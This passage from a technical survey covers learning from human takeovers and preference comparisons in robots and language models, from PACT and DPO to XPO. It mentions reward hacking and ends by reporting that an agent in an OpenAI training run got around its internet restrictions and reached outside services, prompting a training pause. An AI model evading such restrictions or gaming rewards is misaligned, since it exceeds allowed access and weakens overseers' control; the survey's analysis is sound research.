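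PACT traces a takeover back to the mistakes that led to it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) instead predicts the states that the robot would have reached if nobody had stepped in.

At regular intervals, their method predicts the robot's path over the next H steps and shows it to the operator, who decides whether to take over. At each step of a takeover, the program computes the action the policy would have taken and predicts the next L states under that action. It then records L + 1 preferences for the operator's action over the policy's, one for the current state and one for each predicted state.

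Suppose the driver in the lane-keeping example takes over as the wheels touch the line, and L is 10. If the policy takes ten steps per second and the car drifts sideways at 0.44 meters per second, the predicted states extend 0.44 meters beyond the line, and the policy trains on them although the car never crossed it. Unlike Pomerleau, who calculated a new steering angle for each shifted camera image, Cai, Peng and Zhou reuse the same human action in every predicted state. A turn that is right at the line may be too gentle half a meter beyond it, so a larger L covers more of the shoulder but with less reliable preferences. The predictions of how the car moves on the shoulder also have to be accurate.

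### Comparing finished attempts

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) again uses preference queries, here about videos of finished attempts. Judges say which attempt was better on each of several criteria, such as speed, hygiene or damage, rather than which was better overall. For some tasks the judges name the criteria themselves. An overall verdict hides trade-offs between criteria. For example, one attempt at plating toast may use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers it with bare gripper fingers.

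The team uses the judges' answers and the Bradley–Terry model to train a reward model, which takes a video and the name of a criterion and gives a score. The team then retrains the policy to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with their scores written into the instruction. To get good behavior, the user asks for high scores. The robot makes new attempts, the judges compare those, and the cycle repeats.

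This study does begin with imitation. Its starting policy is π0.5, the vision-language-action model mentioned earlier, with 100 to 148 demonstrations added for each of three of the four tasks. The table gives each method's success rate over about 20 attempts per task.

| Method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube into the requested bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
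| Cloning plus successful attempts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall preference, same number of video pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Separate criteria | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The bowl task favors the method with separate criteria, because the request reaches the policy through the scores. The cloned policy receives no scores, so it does no better than chance among the three bowls. Without that task, the averages are 0.73 for separate criteria, 0.39 for overall preferences with more pairs, and 0.31 for cloning, so a large gap remains.

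The overall-preference rows show the method closest to the one Macuglia and colleagues have in mind, and it barely improves on cloning. The number of answers doesn't explain this, since the judges gave 1,492 overall preferences for the toast task, about as many answers as they gave for the 295 pairs they judged on several criteria. Overall preferences did far better in one simulated task, placing two objects in the right order, where they raised success from 0.04 to between 0.73 and 0.79. Their value seems to depend on how many things a judge has to weigh at once.

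The final policy still imitates recorded attempts, so the parts of good behavior must appear somewhere in them. The policy can recombine these parts: in a simulation where all the fast recordings involved the left peg, it learned to reach the right peg quickly too. But if no recorded attempt recovers from a bad position, scoring the attempts won't provide a recovery to imitate.

In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) also started with imitation, training robot arms to fold garments in one style. They then adapted the policies to another style using 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold and 60 of an unwanted one. The experimenters labelled the folds as wanted or unwanted themselves, so nobody judged individual attempts. Twenty of the 60 wanted demonstrations were recorded when a person took over from a partly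 trained policy, which supplied examples from states that ordinary demonstrations had missed.

Over nine tasks with ten runs each, cloning the wanted demonstrations scored 0.56 on average, where 1 is a completely correct fold. The best preference method, RKO, averaged 0.69 and beat cloning on every task. DPO, a standard way to train directly on preferences, averaged 0.55. Scores varied widely between runs, and the team estimated an 87% probability that RKO is better than cloning for trousers and a 70% probability for sleeves. Most failures across all the methods still began when an arm entered a state unlike the training data, although this pattern was stronger with cloning and DPO.

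### A demonstration, a takeover or a comparison

These methods rely on different kinds of feedback about a state the demonstrations don't cover. Take the car half a meter over the line.

| Feedback | What the learner gets | Skill needed | Can it stop harm in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of recovery | A good action at every step of the way back, from a position a person chose | Driving well from a bad position, and reaching it safely | Not applicable, since the policy isn't driving |
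| Takeover | A better action in a state the policy itself reached, and a sign that its own action was unacceptable | Constant attention, quick reactions and control of the machine | Yes, if the operator acts in time |
| Comparison afterwards | Which of two outcomes was better, but no correct action | Judgment only | No |

A demonstration of recovery contains the most detail, but the person who gives it has to guess which bad positions matter. A takeover, like one of DAgger's labels, comes from a state that the learner reached. But after a takeover, nobody can find out whether the car would have corrected itself a moment later.

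*ROVE* (2026) reports that operators who take over a humanoid robot when it is close to failing often move hesitantly or wrongly, and that a policy that treats their actions as expert demonstrations can learn those habits. *ROVE* instead learns a value function from attempts of mixed quality and from videos of people failing and recovering. The videos add examples of failure without putting the robot at risk.

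Comparing trials after they finish is easiest for the judge, who can also consider the whole outcome, including a scratched plate noticed only at the end. However, the comparison comes too late to prevent the damage.

### How consistent the judges are

A judge's standard can shift with what they have already seen, although all these methods assume it stays fixed. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares, and rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route. Its first step received an average rating of +9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen a passable one and −10.8 from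 those who had seen a good one.

The participants were rating improvement, so MacGlashan and colleagues treat feedback as the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the learner's current behavior. An action worth 6 has an advantage of +2 if the learner averages 4, and −2 if it averages 8. Their algorithm, COACH, uses this feedback to update the policy directly. Trainers can then give less praise as the robot masters a task without causing it to unlearn the task. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviors to a small wheeled robot.

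*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reports the same drift in a larger dataset, in which 50 people continuously scored agents in three virtual games for five or ten minutes each. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behavior at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and expect results later.

Their remedy is to turn the scores into comparisons. They pair only clips from the same five-second window, because the person's standard has little time to change, and call a pair equal if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range. Ten clips in a window give 45 pairs. When the scores came from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained on the comparisons beat agents trained on the raw scores in all three games. With scores from all 50 people, they fell slightly behind in one game. Ji and Chen then trained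 a reward model for each person and took a vote of all the models on every pair, which gave the best results with either group.

Voting cancels errors that differ between people, but it would not have helped with the Atari judges who all valued hitting the ball over scoring points.

If a judge becomes stricter and marks both clips down equally, the comparison still gives the same result. This no longer holds when the judge starts to care about different things. As the robot learned to fold shorts, Torne's judges stopped checking whether each fold had happened and began to look for wrinkles. If they had given only a single overall preference, the reward model would have to fit both standards at once. Named criteria keep the early answers about folds separate from the later ones about wrinkles.

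The takeover methods handle this less directly. OHP-RL gives a takeover less weight when the critic rates the policy's current action more highly, which helps with outdated corrections. But neither OHP-RL's trials nor PACT's tested whether two operators would step in at the same moment, or whether one operator's timing would be consistent from hour to hour.

### What small supervised trials can show about safety

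None of the robot studies counts harmful events. PACT and OHP-RL report the share of time the operator was in control, but operators step in when a robot is slow or clumsy as well as when it is dangerous. If that share falls, the robot may have become safer, or the operator may have begun to trust it. Operators who know which method is running may also give the robot more or less leeway, and neither paper describes hiding the method from them.

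HIL-SERL, a baseline for PACT, already relies on operator takeovers, so PACT's results don't show how it compares with reinforcement learning without an operator. If risk is measured by minutes of real-robot training, PACT reduced it by 22% compared with HIL-SERL, from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. Torne and colleagues had the robot make 928 attempts for their judges to compare. They mention that policies trained only on success or failure often dropped plates, but give no total for drops or damage during training.

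Even a trial without accidents would provide little evidence about rare ones. If a policy completes 20 independent attempts without harming anything, its true accident rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 50 such attempts the limit is about 6%, and lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without an accident. These limits apply only to the conditions of the trial, here a tabletop with toast, sandbags and garments.

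Supervision makes trial results harder to interpret, because an accident prevented by a takeover doesn't appear in them. It is also limited by human reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and a person's feedback on it, during which a car at 25 meters per second travels 5 to 20 meters. A driver could still catch the slow drift toward the line, which takes two seconds, but not a sudden swerve. Supervised trials can therefore show that an operator was able to contain the failures that occurred. To estimate what the policy would do alone, a team would have to record the reason for every takeover and judge how many of those situations would have ended in harm without intervention, perhaps by replaying them in simulation.

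## Evidence from language models

Language models are the most widely deployed policies that developers train first by imitation and then on preference comparisons. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A trajectory is a complete response, and the horizon is its length in tokens. The demonstrations are answers written by people. Cloning them means training the model to predict each next token, which the field calls supervised fine-tuning.

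For a language model, an off-support state is a passage that the model produced but no careful writer would have. If a model has just written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it has to continue from that sentence, which good demonstrations don't contain. The model can't erase the mistake, but it can write a correction. It may have learned how from its earlier training on internet text, where people often correct one another. It therefore depends less on its demonstrations than a driving program trained from scratch does.

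### The InstructGPT recipe

At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. They started with GPT-3, a model trained on internet text, and produced InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
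2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to these with the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The imitation-trained model answered 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for moving away from where it started.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the largest imitation-trained model 73% of the time. The better-known figure of 85% comes from a comparison with the original GPT-3, so it also includes the benefit of training on demonstrations.

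The 73% shows that the last two steps improved on imitation, but not why. The test used ordinary customer prompts and didn't separate responses that had gone wrong early from the rest. InstructGPT also took far more human work to train than the imitation-trained model. During imitation training, the error on held-out answers began to rise after one pass through the data, yet further passes improved human ratings. Error on held-out recordings was a similarly poor guide to performance in the driving experiments.

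Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues report in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that developers of the most capable models almost always fitted a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. Developers also used reinforcement learning on models' own outputs to train models for complex reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In 2026, Agnihotri and colleagues still described human feedback as a powerful way to align generative models, but vulnerable to reward hacking.

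### Comparisons without new samples

The InstructGPT recipe combines human comparisons with training on the model's own outputs, and either could explain the gain. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it possible to test them separately because it skips the reward model and fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons. It uses the same loss as PREFINE, but on whole responses instead of single actions.

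In the experiments that follow, "online" training means that the model writes new responses and a reward model scores them. The reward model learned from the same fixed comparisons, and no person judges the new responses. These experiments can therefore show whether training on the model's own responses helps, but not whether new human judgments do.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran both tests in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. To see whether comparisons alone help, they trained one model with DPO and another only to imitate the preferred response in each pair. To test the effect of practice, they varied how many responses the model wrote before learning from them. Each update used 64 responses, so a batch of 256 supplied four updates, and the last of these used responses from a version of the model three updates old.

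They used artificial goals based on length, so that they could measure the true reward.

| Goal | DPO compared with imitating the preferred responses | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Write as little as possible | Much better | Better results |
| Write a response of the usual length | About the same | No clear difference |
| Write as little as possible, after comparisons of mostly very short responses | Much better | Better results, with larger gaps during training |

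Imitation is enough when the best responses are of the usual length, because the model already gives good responses. When the best responses are rare, training has to make them much more likely. Learning which response was worse speeds this up, as does sampling from the current model. DPO on fresh samples combines these methods, and it learned fastest on both versions of the short-response task.

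More realistic data gave similar results. DPO beat imitation of the preferred responses on two sets of general instructions, and fresher samples helped on the one set where the team tested them. Both comparisons used a reward model instead of human judges, so the results depend on how well its scores match people's preferences.

In a small model, DPO training also lowered the probability of the preferred responses along with the rejected ones. The probability moved to responses in neither group, which could be better or worse.

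### How a fixed dataset lets the model drift

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains how such drift can go unnoticed. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the starting model produces the first two with probability 0.5 each and never produces the third. Judges compare the first two and find them equally good. DPO's loss depends only on how much the ratio of those two responses' probabilities has changed. A policy that moves nearly all the probability to the third response, taking equally from the first two, therefore has the same loss as one that never produces it. Like policies A and B in the lane-keeping example, the two differ only where there is no data.

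The problem remains even if training gets more than the relative preference right. DPO treats β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward for response y, where π₀ is the starting model. If β is 0.1, an error of 0.01 in this reward for each of the first two responses can leave 9.5% of the probability on the third.

Online training limits this drift through the penalty in step 3 of the InstructGPT recipe. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts:

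$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \right]$$

The average is over responses from the current policy, so estimating it requires new samples. In the example, the penalty is infinite if the policy gives the third response any probability.

Song and colleagues measure coverage by C, the largest factor by which any policy under consideration multiplies the starting model's probability of a response. For DPO, their theorem bounds the loss by a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implied reward. C must cover every policy that DPO training could return. For online training, C has to cover only policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model, so it can be much smaller.

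Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, but C can still be very large. For example, if each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. The theorem therefore shows what can go wrong with fixed data, but doesn't predict how large the gap will be in practice.

In this analysis, new samples keep the model close to familiar responses, much as BRIDGE's radius keeps candidates close to the clone, but they don't teach it which unfamiliar responses are good. Song and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty with HyPO, which adds it to DPO. HyPO uses new responses from the model to estimate the KL divergence, without scoring their quality. On a task of summarizing online posts, with GPT-4 as judge, adding the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence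 from 69 to 49. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published results for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, so limiting drift probably explains only part of the online advantage.

### Why a reward model can help without new judgments

Online training's benefit is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that online training with a reward model and training the policy directly on the comparisons lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and each stage of training finds the exact optimum.

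Their experiments gave a different result. Both routes used the same summarization task, starting model, human comparisons and DPO loss. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. The online version's win rate, with GPT-4o as judge, was 10 to 12 points higher than ordinary DPO's, however much of the comparison data they used. An online round also improved a model already trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

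Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. They accept that poor coverage contributes, but the gap remained even though both versions had the same form of penalty for leaving the starting model. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely helped, so sample volume doesn't seem to be the reason. The separate reward model ranked new summaries better than the reward implied by a DPO policy did. But it was also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so an ability to handle unfamiliar text can't be the full explanation.

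Their own explanation is that judging is often simpler than doing. In a maze, a reward model only has to recognize a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right direction in every cell. The passenger judging clips in the lane-keeping example has the same advantage. With limited data, training can find a simple rule for judging more easily than a complicated rule for acting. Reinforcement learning then derives the behavior from the simple rule.

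If this is right, a small reward model should be good enough, and the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best summary as larger ones. For two-word summaries, an online round added only about one point to the win rate. It added nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a particular human summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A model has to know the human summary to judge by ROUGE-L, and if it knows the summary, it can also write it.

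Coverage could also explain the two-word result, since there are far fewer possible responses and a fixed set of comparisons covers them better. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain this way. But all these experiments concern summaries, and three of the five researchers, including Bagnell, had also worked on the coverage paper, so the evidence is limited in scope and not fully independent.

The usual argument for methods like DAgger is that the learner can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to a language model that can't backtrack. If they are right, the success of online training on text is weak evidence that preference comparisons correct a policy in states its demonstrations missed.

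### Answers the model almost never gives

Practice on the model's own outputs has a further limit, which is that a judge can't prefer an answer that never appears. Suppose a model has a probability of 0.001 of giving a good answer to a hard question. The chance that 100 samples include at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. It takes 693 samples to reach an even chance and about 3,000 to reach 95%. If the probability is one in a million, an even chance takes about 693,000. Until then, the judge compares one poor answer with another, much as the Atari judge compared clips of *Montezuma's Revenge* in which nobody scored.

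In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that online DPO can fail for this reason even when a judge labels new responses in every round. For any small β, they construct a problem with two possible answers in which the starting model rarely gives the better one. With substantial probability, every policy from the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds then falls short by at least 1/8. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

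A small β matters because it lets the policy change a lot. If the policy always gives an answer that had a probability of 0.001 at the start, its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln 1000, or about 6.9. The penalty is β times this divergence, so it is 0.69 with a β of 0.1 and 0.069 with a β of 0.01. With a large β, the penalty could outweigh the benefit of adopting the rare answer, even after the judge has seen it.

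Their method, XPO, encourages the model to try other answers. In each round, the current model writes one response, the starting model writes another, and the judge picks the better. Leaving out the prompts, XPO then chooses the policy that minimizes

$$\alpha \sum_i \ln \pi(\tilde y_i) + L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

The first term is the exploration bonus, which is computed over the starting model's responses ỹ and scaled by α. The second is the DPO loss on all the pairs judged so far. Because XPO minimizes the sum of the two, the bonus lowers the probability of responses that the starting model tends to give.

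Suppose there are only two answers, a common one and a rare one. As long as both responses in every pair are the common answer, the DPO loss is the same for every policy, so only the bonus changes the policy. It lowers the probability of the common answer, which raises that of the rare one. If the rare answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the chance of seeing it in 100 samples rises from 10% to 99%. The judge can then compare the two answers, and training on these comparisons raises the rare answer's probability further if it is better and lowers it again if it is worse.

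Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution covers the policies, rather than how well the starting model does. With two answers, an even mixture gives each a probability of 0.5, so no policy can make either more than twice as likely. But a policy can make the rare answer up to 1,000 times as likely as it is under the starting model.

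For long responses, even the best mixture may cover the possibilities poorly. Moving away from the usual answers can also make nonsense more likely, and XPO relies on the judge to reject it. If a fixed reward model replaced the judge, the bonus could lead the policy to responses that the reward model overrates. The experimental evidence is preliminary. Xie and colleagues report that XPO matched versions of DPO without this bonus while using significantly fewer comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues' method, PSPL, also explores deliberately and did better than earlier methods, but they didn't test it on text.

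### Where the analogy with robots fails

Generating 25 summaries to find a good one takes little compute and harms nobody, whereas a robot that made 25 attempts at plating toast might break several plates. The language model's developers also know exactly what each action does, because it adds a token to the text. They therefore don't have to estimate the dynamics, and the need to do so was the main reason that BRIDGE's guaranteed radius was so large. They can also safely start the model from any passage, including a bad one.

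For these reasons, researchers who train language models measure comparisons, computing time and wins, but not risky interactions. Their results therefore don't show whether preference-guided exploration is safer than online reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT recipe combines the two, using comparisons to learn the reward and reinforcement learning to explore.

Sampling becomes riskier once a model can run code, send messages or query websites during training, because a sample may then have effects outside the text that nobody can undo. The large number of samples adds to the risk. If an attempt has a 0.001 probability of producing a harmful action, 100,000 training attempts will produce about 100 harmful actions, and a bonus for unusual behavior could raise that number.

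In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.
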